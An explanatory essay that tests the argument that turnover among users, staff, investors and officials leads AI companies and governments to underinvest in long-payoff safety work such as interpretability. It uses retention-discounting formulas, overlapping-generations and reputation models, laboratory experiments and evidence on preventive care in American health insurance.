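# Does turnover among users, staff, investors and officials cause underinvestment in long-payoff AI safety?

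## The claim and the terms it uses

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through error, misuse or behaviour their developers did not intend. Some of this work brings benefits within weeks, but some takes money and time now and reduces harm only years later. By then, many of the people who bore the burden have moved on: users have switched to another service, employees have changed jobs, investors have sold their shares and officials have left office. On one view, this turnover leads AI companies and governments to do too little of the work whose benefits take years to arrive. No study appears to have measured the effect directly, so the case for and against rests largely on evidence from other fields, including health insurance, labour economics and corporate finance.

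Suppose a company that develops large AI models has $60 million to spend on safety. One group of engineers proposes a content filter, a program that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The filter would be running this quarter and would reduce harmful answers immediately. Another group proposes three years of interpretability, which is research into how a model works inside. If the research succeeds, the company could inspect a future model for dangerous tendencies before releasing it. That benefit would come later and is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to an output, and that existing interpretability techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who misuse them.

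The filter may not be the cheaper of the two proposals. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it uses (Constantin, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). But such monitoring protects people from the day it starts running. The two proposals differ mainly in when the benefit arrives and who will still be around to receive it.

*Turnover* is the replacement of a group's members over time; the groups that matter here are users, staff, shareholders and officials. The *retention rate* is the share of a group still present after a stated period, usually a year. *Tenure* is how long a person or organisation stays in a role, and a *horizon* is how far ahead a decision-maker counts costs and benefits. A decision-maker's horizon can be longer or shorter than their tenure. A minister with eighteen months left in office may care a great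 deal about 2040, while an engineer who will stay for twenty years may think only about the next release. The argument from turnover depends on short tenure generally shortening horizons.

*Long-payoff safety work* takes resources now and mainly reduces harm from AI systems built or used years later. The interpretability programme counts as long-payoff work, unlike the filter, but the difference is one of degree, because interpretability research can also help engineers find faults in today's models. An *externality* is a harm or benefit to people who have no part in the decision that causes it.

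### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument goes as follows.

1. Long-payoff safety work costs something now and pays off later.
2. Users, staff, investors and officials each bear part of the cost.
3. Many of them will have left by the time the benefit arrives.
4. People who leave can neither take the benefit with them nor sell it.
5. The people who replace them do not repay them.

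The conclusion is that users, staff, investors and officials will want less long-payoff AI safety work than its benefits justify, and that companies and governments will therefore do too little of it.

Each group gives up something different for long-payoff safety work. Users face higher prices or less convenience, for instance when a company spends on research what it could have spent on a faster or cheaper service. Staff put in effort and give up more visible projects. Investors accept lower returns for a time. Officials use up political capital, the limited goodwill they could have used for something voters would notice before the next election. The longer the wait and the lower the retention rate, the less likely it is that any one of these people will still be in their group when the benefits arrive.

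Departure does no damage by itself, however, if the person leaving has a *saleable claim*, meaning a right to future benefits that they can sell to whoever comes next. An owner who insulates a flat may recover the money when the flat is sold, but a tenant who does the same leaves the insulation behind. In AI, the clearest example of a saleable claim is a share. If buyers know about the interpretability programme and expect it to raise later profits, a shareholder who sells after a year receives some of the benefit in the price. A user who cancels a subscription has nothing comparable to sell. An employee's position depends on whether they own shares, and an official can at most hope for credit later.

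Customers who arrive in year four may well pay more for a safer model, but that money goes to the company and does not repay the customers of year one. A company that expects to outlast its present customers can bear the cost of safety work itself and recover it from later ones. Turnover among users therefore reduces safety work only if the company cannot do this, or if the people running it have short time horizons.

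The fourth premise, that people who leave lose the benefit, is false for harms that would reach them anyway. Someone who leaves an AI company, or stops using its products, still lives in the world those products affect. If the interpretability programme prevents a disaster in 2031, a person who cancelled a subscription in 2027 gains as much as a person who kept one. Each person's contribution still adds almost nothing to their own safety, and nearly all of the benefit goes to others. But this externality is a separate problem that would exist even if nobody left. The argument from turnover is stronger where the benefit depends on staying, as with a more reliable product for customers, fewer lawsuits for the company or public credit for an official.

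The five premises also rest on the assumption that the people who come and go influence the company, since high turnover in a group it ignores would not affect its investment in safety. Users influence the company through what they buy, staff through what they agree to build, investors through votes and the share price, and officials through laws and budgets.

### Three benchmarks for "too little"

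*Underinvestment* means spending less than some benchmark, and people who agree that AI companies underinvest in safety may have different benchmarks in mind. The benchmark could be the level of spending that would maximize the company's own long-run profit, the level that would be best for the AI industry as a whole, or the level that would be best for society.

Suppose the interpretability programme could employ up to three research teams at $20 million each, and each additional team would find less than the one before. The table gives invented figures in millions of dollars, with later gains discounted to their value today. Each wider group includes the narrower ones.

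| Team | Cost | Gain to the company | Gain to all AI companies | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 45 | 90 |
| B | 20 | 14 | 28 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 6 | 12 | 35 |

A company that cares only about its own long-run profit funds only team A, and by that benchmark it has made no mistake. The industry as a whole would have done better if team B had been funded too, and society would have done better with all three. The company saved $40 million by stopping at A, but left undone work worth $95 million to society.

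The example so far involves no turnover, which is why the choice of benchmark matters so much. If the managers expect to leave within two years and so decline to fund even team A, the company underinvests by the standard of its own long-run profit, and the managers' short tenure is the reason. Longer tenure would restore team A but not B and C, which were never profitable for the company. Turnover among officials could affect B and C, because governments are the bodies that could require or pay for those teams, and a short-lived government may not do so.

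Formal models also produce gaps of this kind without any turnover. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because a business with fewer costly accidents gains at its rivals' expense. The language model's supplier may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not fully compensate it for the value its safety work creates. The sequence of decisions happens only once, and no player is replaced. Tsoy considers lower-impact errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and sets catastrophic risks aside, so the result applies more to the filter than to the interpretability programme.

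For research, there is a more familiar reason to expect the company's interest to differ from the industry's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a company doing exploratory safety research pays large fixed costs at the start, while the results spill over to others. It concludes that we should strongly suspect an undersupply of this research. The conclusion is inferred from the economics of research in general, not measured at AI companies, but it fits interpretability well because rivals can read a published method without having paid to develop it.

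The answer changes again when we consider society's interest instead of the industry's. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising companies would slow down together without government intervention. They find that slowing down is easier to sustain if the companies count any of the losses that fall on society. Competition adds another pressure. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) treats the prize for arriving first as distinct from both impatience and harm to others.

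Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so profit is not its only formal aim. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it offered shares to the public, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not determine whether the company should fund one team or three.

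### Delayed harm and company incentives

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped to prepare, supports part of the argument. In a passage on market failures, Bengio and colleagues write that private actors have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". Turnover could explain why delay weakens incentives, but the passage does not give a reason, and there are other possible ones. A company may discount later losses heavily even if its managers never change, or it may expect that no court will connect a harm in 2031 with a decision in 2026.

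The other causes that Bengio and colleagues describe do not depend on turnover. Many harms fall on third parties rather than the developer, as when somebody uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Liability is unclear because responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and outsiders rarely have full information about how a company managed the risk. These causes make underinvestment by society's benchmark plausible, so even if somebody produced evidence of underinvestment, it would not show that turnover was to blame.

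### What AI companies spend on safety now

There are few public figures on safety spending, and they measure different things. The most direct one comes from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how AI developers allocate computing power, or compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is one company's estimate for about a week. It is a share of research compute rather than the whole budget, so it leaves out salaries, which may be the larger expense for some kinds of safety research. It also can't be compared with OpenAI's 20%, which measures the extra compute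 that monitoring requires.

Headcounts give a similar impression, but from weaker data. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staffing and compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside spending on more powerful systems. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of that column, reports that roughly 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or about 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The count has no stated definition of safety work, so it is unclear whether it includes, for example, an engineer who maintains a content filter. Including a few hundred more people would double the percentage.

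A third approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures the share of each company's published research that concerns safety. In a second posting of the analysis under the same title, its author warns that the measurement is accurate but only doubtfully connected to the quantity of real interest. A company has commercial reasons to keep its best methods for building stronger models secret and fewer reasons to hide its safety findings, so safety may make up a larger share of its publications than of its research.

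Even a precise percentage would not show whether a company spends too little, because that depends on what the next dollar would achieve. The argument from turnover also depends on separating work that pays off this quarter from work that pays off in several years, and none of these figures does that. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose regular, audited disclosures that would partly fill this gap. Companies would report the compute used for classifiers that check for misuse separately from the compute used for research that does little to make models more capable. The published example puts each at 4%, but those numbers are only illustrative. Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities research is hard to separate cleanly from other research. Their scheme counts work with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, so an interpretability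 programme that also helped engineers build stronger models could be left out of the safety figures entirely.

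## What leaving does to the value of a delayed benefit

The longer people have to wait for a benefit, the more their chance of leaving reduces its value to them. Suppose someone can give something up now for a benefit *B* that arrives after *T* years, but receives it only if they are still in their group. Let *q* be the yearly retention rate and *r* the *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which people mark down a later benefit relative to an immediate one. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 today.

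The chance of still being in the group is q after one year, q × q after two years and q^T after T years. Discounting divides the benefit by 1 + r for each year of waiting. The value today is therefore:

B × (q / (1 + r))^T

Paying the cost makes sense only if the benefit is at least ((1 + r) / q)^T times as large. For the three-year interpretability programme, at a discount rate of 10%, the benefit must be at least 1.33 times the cost if nobody leaves. If 80% stay each year, about half of the original group will remain at the end, and the required multiple rises to 2.6. If 50% stay each year, one person in eight will remain, and the multiple rises to 10.6. The table gives the required multiple for other waits.

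| Wait | Nobody leaves | 80% stay each year | 50% stay each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 years | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| 5 years | 1.6 | 4.9 | 51.5 |
| 10 years | 2.6 | 24.2 | 2,656 |

Leaving has the same effect as a higher discount rate. At 80% retention, a person who discounts at 10% should behave like a permanent member who discounts at 37.5%. At 50% retention the equivalent rate is 120%. Turnover hardly changes the value of a content filter that starts working this quarter, but it can wipe out the value of research that takes ten years.

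The right q is the retention rate of whoever would receive the benefit. An AI company that makes its product safer keeps the improvement when a customer leaves, so it should use its own chance of surviving for T years. A customer paying a higher price for that improvement should use their own chance of still being a customer after T years.

### Early leavers and people who come back

Assuming a constant retention rate gives the wrong answer when most of the people who leave do so early. *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting* (Fader and Hardie, 2010) follows an invented group of 10,000 subscribers, a third of whom have a 90% chance of renewing each year, while the rest have a 50% chance. After one year 6,334 remain, and in the following years 4,367, 3,264 and 2,604. The yearly retention rate climbs from 63% to 80%, although no subscriber becomes more loyal, because the less loyal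 subscribers leave sooner and the loyal ones make up a growing share of the group.

Someone who assumed that the first year's 63% retention rate held every year would expect 25% of the group to remain after three years, and would require a benefit of 5.2 times the cost. In fact 33% remain, so a benefit of 4.1 times the cost is enough. The error is much larger over ten years, because the constant rate implies that 1% of the group will remain, while the actual mix of subscribers leaves almost 12%.

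How long someone has already stayed also helps predict whether they will leave. Fader and Hardie calculate that a subscriber who has renewed four times has an 84% chance of belonging to the loyal third. For that subscriber, the three-year benefit needs to be only about 2.1 times the cost.

The error from using one overall retention rate depends on how much customers differ. Fader and Hardie compare two customer bases that each lose a fifth of their new subscribers in the first year. Using one overall rate understates the value of future payments by 12% when the subscribers are fairly similar, and by 41% when they are a mixture of very loyal and very disloyal people. A company with high turnover may therefore still have a core of customers who will be there when safety work pays off. It has more reason to invest than its average retention rate suggests if it plans around those customers, and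 less if it is mainly trying to win new ones.

People who leave may come back. The formula counts only those who stay without a break, but a user who returns in time for the safer product gains as much from it as one who never left. Suppose that 20% of the people who are away return each year. At 80% retention, 61% of the original group would then be present after three years, and the required multiple would fall from 2.6 to 2.2. At 50% retention, about 30% would be present instead of 12.5%, and the multiple would fall from 10.6 to 4.4. This matters for AI services because a person can cancel a subscription and restart it within minutes.

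### What a leaver keeps

So far we have assumed that people who leave get none of the delayed benefit. Whether this is true depends on where the benefit is: in the customer, in the product, in an employee's head or in public knowledge.

A health insurer that pays for a vaccination gets no further savings from it if the customer changes insurers, because the protection goes with the customer. This is why retention rates matter so much to insurers. A safer AI product is the opposite case, because the company keeps the improvement and the departing customer loses it.

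Employees also take their knowledge with them when they leave. A researcher who has learned to find hidden faults in a model can use that skill at the next company, perhaps for higher pay. The company that paid for the training loses the skill, although it keeps any software the researcher wrote. If the researcher published the method, everybody can use it, and nobody loses access by leaving. In that case, turnover doesn't reduce the value of the work to the people who paid for it, and any underinvestment would come from the externality alone.

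The interpretability programme could produce all of these benefits at once: trained researchers, internal tools, a safer product and published methods. A small addition to the formula allows for this. Let *k* be the share of the benefit that a person receives even if they leave. The value today is then:

B / (1 + r)^T × (q^T + k × (1 − q^T))

If k is zero, this is the original formula, and if k is one, the retention rate drops out and only ordinary discounting remains. At 50% retention over three years, someone who would keep half the benefit after leaving needs a benefit of 2.4 times the cost instead of 10.6. Even a rough estimate of k can therefore matter more than a precise retention rate.

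### What a leaver can sell

The example of the insulated flat shows how much a saleable claim can be worth. Suppose a tenant and an owner live in identical flats, and both will move out after two years. Insulation would cost $3,000 and save $500 a year in heating for twelve years. At a discount rate of 10%, two years of savings are worth about $870 today, so the tenant doesn't insulate.

The owner gets the same two years of savings and then sells the flat to someone who can expect ten more. A buyer who also discounts at 10% would pay about $3,070 extra for those ten years, which is worth $2,540 to the owner today. The owner's total gain is about $3,400, so the insulation is worth its cost.

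This works only if the buyer knows about the insulation, which is hidden inside the walls. If the buyer is doubtful and pays for only half of the remaining savings, the owner's total gain falls to about $2,140, and the owner would refuse to insulate, just as the tenant did. The tenant could also try to persuade the landlord to pay, because the landlord will still own the flat when the next tenant arrives and can charge a higher rent. An AI company with a changing set of customers is in much the same position as the landlord.

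Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, describes several ways for people to profit from an investment that mainly benefits their successors. Shareholders can sell their shares, and members of a country club can recover the cost of a new golf course if they can sell their memberships. A binding contract with successors would also work, but they have usually not arrived when the investment has to be made. Users of an AI service can do none of this. Anyone can open an account, so nobody would pay a departing user for one.

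The table applies both questions, where the benefit is and whether the leaver can sell a claim on it, to the four groups.

| Group | Where the benefit is | What a leaver keeps | What a leaver can sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Mainly in the product | Protection from harms that would reach everyone | Nothing |
| Staff | In the company's tools and models, and in their own heads | Skills and professional standing | Shares, if they own any |
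| Investors | In the company's later profits | Only what the general public gets | Their shares, at a price that depends on what buyers know |
| Officials | In laws, public bodies and public safety | Their own safety as citizens, and perhaps some credit | Nothing |

The fourth premise is therefore weakest for investors, although share prices may not reflect investments that buyers cannot see. It is strongest for users and officials, if the benefit depends on staying. For staff, its strength is in between and depends largely on how the company pays them.

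### Organisations that outlive their members

The main theoretical objection to the argument from turnover is that an organisation can last much longer than anyone in it. Universities have existed for centuries with a constantly changing staff. Their members may have good reason to work for the future if each generation rewards the one before it.

Cremer argues in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) that people with limited careers will cooperate more when they belong to an organisation with no end date. In Cremer's model, as Rangel describes it, members choose how much effort to put in, and output depends on their combined effort.

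An invented example shows why this can work. An organisation has ten members who each stay for ten years, with one person joining and one leaving each year. A member who works hard for a year loses 6 and produces 10, which all ten members share equally. The group gains overall, but the worker gets back only 1. Suppose members expect one another to work hard for nine years and ease off in the tenth. If anyone eases off early, everyone permanently stops working hard.

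A member who shirks in the ninth year saves 5 on balance but loses the 9 they would have received in the tenth year from the work of nine junior colleagues. Shirking therefore leaves a member worse off until the final year, when there is no future reward left to lose. This fits Cremer's finding that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks.

The example works only if members stay long enough to collect their reward and can see whether their colleagues have done their share. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves more generally that groups can sustain almost any mutually beneficial arrangement if members stay and overlap with one another for long enough. A research team that replaces most of its members every two years may not meet that condition.

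A more basic difficulty in applying Cremer's model to long-payoff safety work is that effort in the model benefits only the people who are in the organisation at the time. Rangel studies the harder case, in which selfish members can invest in something that helps only their successors. If that is the only decision they make, they invest nothing, because they already enjoy what earlier members left them and gain nothing by leaving something themselves.

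Rangel's solution is to link this investment to a payment from younger to older generations, such as a pension. Suppose each generation pays 10 towards its predecessors' pensions and later receives a pension it values at 30, a net gain of 20. If successors will pay pensions only to people who also invested in the future, each generation will invest up to 20 to keep its pension.

Oddly, this means the most that members will invest doesn't depend on how much good the investment does. They would pay for a safety programme that costs 15 but not for one that costs 25, even if the second prevented a hundred times as much harm. The threat to withhold the pension must also be credible. Rangel finds that making pensions compulsory can reduce voluntary investment in successors, because people who will receive a pension anyway have less to lose by not investing.

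In an AI company, later staff might reward earlier ones through promotions, bonuses or the value of their shares. Those rewards would support long-payoff safety work only if they depended on having done it. If shares rise because of a popular new product, the people who neglected safety research gain along with those who carried it out.

Researchers and officials are not purely selfish, and Rangel considers two kinds of altruism. If people care as much about their successors' overall welfare as about their own, the organisation behaves as if it had a single permanent member, and the underinvestment disappears. If they care only about providing a particular good, such as a clean environment, they will invest something, but they will reach the best level only if the investment is linked to some other reward.

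All these arrangements require newcomers to know what happened before they arrived. Suppose Ben refuses to pay Ana's pension, and Carla punishes Ben by refusing to pay his. Dev, who arrives next, has to know that Ben refused to pay Ana to tell that Carla was punishing Ben and not just keeping the money. If Dev cannot find out, Carla may lose her own pension for punishing Ben. She is therefore safer paying him, which leaves Ben no reason to pay Ana.

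Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, shows that even mild gaps in what people know about the past can have this effect. Payments between generations can survive if people sometimes choose at random, but those arrangements collapse once preferences vary slightly. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, likewise finds that cooperation is impossible in certain games if new entrants see only recent history. An AI company could reduce this problem by keeping good records of who did which safety work and why, provided its staff read them.

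### Laboratory tests

Laboratory experiments suggest that turnover makes people more short-sighted. The most useful one is in *Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues, 2015). Its 162 participants played in groups of three, and in each round every player chose from 1 to 11 tokens, which represented emissions. Choosing seven tokens earned a player the most in the current round, but every token reduced what the group's members could earn in later rounds. The best long-run choice was four each, or 12 for the group. After each round there was a three-in-four chance of another.

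When the same people played throughout, groups chose an average of 13.6 tokens, which is close to the ideal. When new people took over in each round and earned money only from their own round, the average rose to 18.0. That was still below the 21 tokens that purely selfish players would have chosen, so some of them seem to have cared about their successors without any financial reason.

The researchers also ran a version in which new people took over each round but were paid for their successors' results as well as their own. These players had as much financial reason to care about the future as permanent players, yet they averaged 15.3 tokens. The difference from permanent players is not statistically significant in simple averages, but an analysis of how choices changed over time found permanent groups heading towards 12 tokens and these groups towards 16.

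Sherstyuk and colleagues attribute part of the gap to uncertainty about what later players will do. Holding back achieves little if your successors will waste what you saved. A researcher with shares in an AI company could have the same worry about a three-year project that the next manager may cancel. But the experiment had only four to six chains of groups in each version, and its "generations" lasted a couple of hours.

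Tests of overlapping membership have been less encouraging for Cremer's theory. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compares replacing the members of two-person organisations one at a time with replacing both at once. It finds "at best weak support" for the idea that overlap increases cooperation. Newcomers did respond to the organisation's history, but not enough to make much difference. In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998), participants who received no advice on how to play also failed to take advantage of the links between generations. Such cooperation is possible in theory, but people don't seem to achieve it easily.

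### Selling a good name

Successors can also reward their predecessors by paying for the organisation's reputation. *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) begins with a buyer who must decide whether to trust a seller. If the buyer doesn't, both get 0. If the buyer does and the seller acts honestly, both get 1. If the seller cheats, the seller gets 2 and the buyer loses 1. In a single transaction the seller does best by cheating, so a sensible buyer won't trust the seller. A seller who expects to stay in business indefinitely may act honestly to keep the buyer's trust.

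Kreps pointed out that a short-lived seller can have the same incentive if the business has a name that outlasts its owner. Suppose the seller buys the name for a price *p*, trades for one period and then resells it for *p*. If the seller cheats, the name becomes worthless. An honest seller ends up with 1 and a dishonest one with 2 − *p*, so honesty is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1.

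Employees also need to trust their employer, and no employment contract can cover everything that might happen. *A Retrospective* (Itoh, 2016), an account of Kreps's work on organisations, describes corporate culture as shared principles that help employees judge whether the employer has acted fairly in a situation nobody foresaw. An AI company might have a principle that it never releases a model before an internal team has examined it. If managers broke this rule, staff would notice even if customers did not, and some might resign.

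A weakness of Kreps's theory is that a name has value only if people expect it to. If customers decide that no name can be trusted, owners have no reason to protect one. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) gives a firmer reason for names to have value. In its model, some owners are more competent than others, and customers can't tell them apart, so a name's good record is useful evidence of competence. Names then have a price, provided customers can't see when ownership changes. But a good name doesn't guarantee a competent owner, because some less competent owners always buy good names too.

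Tadelis (2001), in *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism*, also models owners' effort. Owners stop trying as they approach retirement unless there is a market for names, which gives old and young owners equal reason to work hard, because a success makes the name more valuable whether its owner keeps it or sells it. This directly answers the argument from turnover, but the success or failure has to become known before the owner sells. In a related model, Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, finds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

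A reputation can keep its value when a business is sold, even if customers know about the sale. *Selling Reputation When Going out of Business* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2004) considers German doctors who sell their practices when they retire. Patients can see that the doctor is new, but practices with many privately insured patients, who bring in higher fees, still sell for more. A good doctor will pay more than a bad one for such a practice, since a bad doctor would soon lose those patients. Patients can therefore reasonably trust the newcomer. However, the paper's model assumes that patients learn how good a doctor is after one treatment. Users of an AI system can quickly judge whether it is fast or helpful, but not whether it has a dangerous tendency that will appear only in unusual circumstances.

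However, Filipovich (2000) finds that selling names does not improve outcomes, and can make them worse, in economies with a limited number of generations and imperfectly informed buyers.

### When outsiders cannot see the safety work

A large AI company plausibly meets most of the conditions of these theories. Its name is valuable, and its shareholders can sell their stake in that name at any time. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, points out that trust breaks down if a seller can easily start again under a new name, but that would be difficult for such a company. The condition most likely to fail is that neglect must come to light before the people responsible have left.

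Suppose the managers of an AI company cancel the interpretability programme and sell their shares two years later. If nobody discovers a problem until year five, they will get the full price. In Kreps's example, a dishonest seller who sold the name before being discovered would end up with 2 instead of 2 − p, so honesty would not pay however valuable the name was. If the chance of discovery before the sale is *d*, the dishonest seller can expect 2 − d × p, so honesty pays only when p is greater than 1/d. With a 10% chance of discovery, the name would have to be worth more than ten times what the seller gains by cheating.

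Tadelis's theory has the same problem. If the research has neither succeeded nor failed by the time of the sale, the company's record is the same whether or not anyone did the work. Even a long record may be a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, since a careless company can go years without one.

A careful company can also have bad luck, and customers who can't tell bad luck from negligence will sometimes punish it, which reduces the reward for being careful. Cabral shows that this makes trust harder to sustain, because the more often careful work fails, the more a seller must value future income to stay honest. As an invented example, suppose the seller's effort costs half of what a working product is worth to the buyer. If careful work always succeeded, the seller would be honest as long as income in the next period was worth more than 50% as much as income today. If careful work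 failed 40% of the time, future income would have to be worth more than 83% as much.

Cremer's theory holds up better because it depends on what colleagues can see, not what customers can see. An engineer usually knows whether a neighboring team is doing serious interpretability work or has moved on to something else. But colleagues may not know for years whether the work was good, and by then, in a company with high turnover, few people who remember who did it will still be there to reward them.

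Better information for outsiders would help with the problems that Kreps and Tadelis describe. The audited disclosures of computing power that Dean and Larsen propose would let share buyers check, before deciding what to pay, whether a company had cut its safety research. The disclosures would be less useful for judging the quality of that research, because a company can use a lot of computing power on research that leads nowhere.

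## Health insurance: turnover and preventive care

American health insurance provides the best measurements of what happens when customers leave before an investment pays off. Most Americans under 65 get insurance through an employer or buy it themselves, and they often change insurer when they change jobs or find a cheaper policy. At 65, most move to Medicare, the federal programme for older people. When an insurer pays for preventive care, such as cancer screening or help managing diabetes, the savings come later and go to whichever insurer the patient has by then.

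Suppose a diabetes programme costs an insurer $400 per patient and prevents $150 of medical bills in each of the next five years. It saves $750 in total, so it is worth the money. *Commitment, Competition, and Preventive Care Provision* (Li, 2023) covers a market where a single insurer keeps, on average, only 53% of its members from one year to the next. At that rate, the insurer that paid for the programme can expect only about $162 of the savings, even before discounting, and the rest goes to its rivals and to Medicare.

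An insurer that pays for no preventive care still gains when patients arrive from rivals that did pay for it. Economists call this free riding. Herring (2010), in *Suboptimal provision of preventive healthcare due to expected enrollee turnover*, presents a simple model of it and tests it on data from the Community Tracking Study's household survey. The test uses how often people in each local market had previously changed insurer because of their jobs, since insurers can use that history to predict how long new members will stay. Directly comparing insurers with high and low turnover could mislead, because members may leave an insurer whose care is poor.

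Where this turnover was higher, people used significantly less preventive care. Turnover had no effect on their use of acute care (treatment for immediate problems). If people in high-turnover areas were generally less inclined to see a doctor, they should have used less acute care too.

### Employers' and insurers' incentives

Job changes also affect employers, many of which pay their workers' medical bills directly and use an insurer only to process the claims. *Dynamic Inefficiencies in an Employment-Based Health Insurance System* (Fang and Gavazza, 2011) reports that more than 80% of American firms with over 5,000 employees did so. Its model assumes that health makes a worker more productive in any job, and that the worker and employer decide together how much to spend on it.

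Suppose a treatment would make a worker $100 more productive next year, but other employers would raise the worker's pay by only $60. If the worker has a 30% chance of leaving, the treatment is worth $88 to the worker and the current employer together (70% of $100 plus 30% of $60). They would turn down a treatment that costs $90, even though it would produce $100 at any employer. The remaining $12 is the next employer's expected gain.

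Data from two large American surveys fit this model. Fang and Gavazza compared people whose job tenure differed by one standard deviation. Workers with the longer tenure had medical spending about $500 a year higher, while people over 65 who had stayed longer in their main job spent about $4,160 a year less. Poor health can cause people to change jobs, so they also used events such as plant closures, which end jobs for reasons unrelated to a worker's health.

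From these figures, Fang and Gavazza estimate that an extra dollar of health spending during 45 years of work saves about $2.80 during 15 years of retirement. They call the calculation very rough, and it leaves out discounting. If the spending and the savings are each spread evenly over those years, the return falls to about $1.08 at a discount rate of 3% and to 77 cents at 4%. Someone who considered only medical bills might therefore reject much of this spending even if nobody changed jobs, although these figures don't include the value of better health.

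Insurers also lose customers because policies are hard to compare. Employers find better offers only gradually, and they switch when they do. If they knew every price, identical policies would cost the same and employers would have little reason to switch. *Unhealthy Insurance Markets* (Cebul, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2011) estimates that the difficulty of comparing policies increases turnover by 64% for the average policy, and that it let insurers charge employers about $34.4 billion more in 1997.

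*Employer-Based Insurance Markets and Investments in Health* (Cebul, Herschman and colleagues, 2007), an earlier version of this research, shows how turnover raises the return an insurer needs. Without turnover, an insurer should keep spending on its members' health until the last dollar saves just enough each year to cover the interest rate. With turnover, the savings must also cover the rate at which customers leave. The paper found that about 21% of policies ended each year, more than a third of them because a whole employer group left. At an interest rate of 5%, an insurer would therefore need a return of about 26%, and would pass up a programme that returned 15%. In this model the cheapest insurers invest the most, because rivals rarely undercut them and their customers stay longer.

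### Hiring trends as a test

Li provides the most detailed evidence, from the insurance exchanges, where people without employer or government insurance can buy their own. The exchanges were established in 2014 under the Affordable Care Act. About 3% of Americans use them, and they choose a policy each year. About 73% of members are still on the exchange after one year and 27% after five. If 73% stayed each year, only 21% would remain after five, so the people most likely to leave seem to leave early, like Fader and Hardie's subscribers. Li last revised the paper in September 2025, so some estimates from the 2023 draft may have changed.

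The law already required insurers to cover all eight preventive services that Li examined, including vaccinations, cancer screening and diabetes care. Yet the share of eligible people who received them averaged about 20 percentage points below the government's targets. Many people don't know which tests they need, so insurers can increase use by sending reminders or paying doctors a bonus for each completed test.

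Insurers do seem to influence how much preventive care their members use. When one insurer left Utah's exchange in 2018, its former members came to use preventive care at about the same rate as their new insurers' existing members. *The Role of Insurers in Health Care Spending and Production*, by Handel, Holmes and colleagues, also finds that Utah's insurers differ considerably in their effects on spending and care for patients with diabetes, high blood pressure and other chronic conditions.

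To measure the effect of turnover, Li used turnover caused by hiring rather than by the quality of the insurance. When an industry hires heavily across the country, more people take new jobs in the states where that industry is large. Some of them get insurance from their new employer and leave the exchange. Li combined national hiring trends in each industry with each state's earlier mix of industries to predict how many people would leave. About one more member left the exchange for every 43 additional people who started new jobs.

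A one-point increase in turnover reduced preventive spending by $5.31 per member, about 5% of the average of $107. It also reduced the share of eligible people who received preventive care by 0.78 percentage points, compared with an average of 65%. Neither estimate is precise. The 95% confidence interval for spending runs from about $0.70 to $10, and the effect on the share receiving care is statistically significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level.

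Li also tested whether insurers were responding to the loss of future savings. If they were, turnover should not affect services that bring no later savings, such as tests for the cause of a sore throat, and Li found no clear effect on these. Turnover did reduce diabetes care and the use of asthma medication, which can save money fairly soon. But it had no clear effect on help with quitting smoking, which takes longer to pay off. Perhaps insurers are already so unlikely to collect very distant savings that slightly more turnover makes no difference. If so, a small improvement in retention would do little to encourage the investments that take longest to pay off.

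### One insurer instead of two

Li then built a model of Utah's exchange, where two insurers competed in 2019. In the model, the insurers set premiums and decide how much to spend on prevention each year. Customers choose a policy, and the preventive care they receive reduces their medical costs starting the following year. Li estimated customers' preferences from the insurance records of Utah residents and took figures for the savings from medical research. If the share of members receiving preventive care rises by 10 percentage points, average yearly costs per member grow by about $85 less.

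Customers in this model value the preventive care at only about $9, so an insurer attracts few people by offering more of it. More than four fifths of the insurer's gain comes from higher profits in later years, which the insurer may lose if customers leave. Adding a competitor reduces the expected savings by 28%, and a ten-percentage-point fall in the share of people who stay on the exchange reduces them by 15%.

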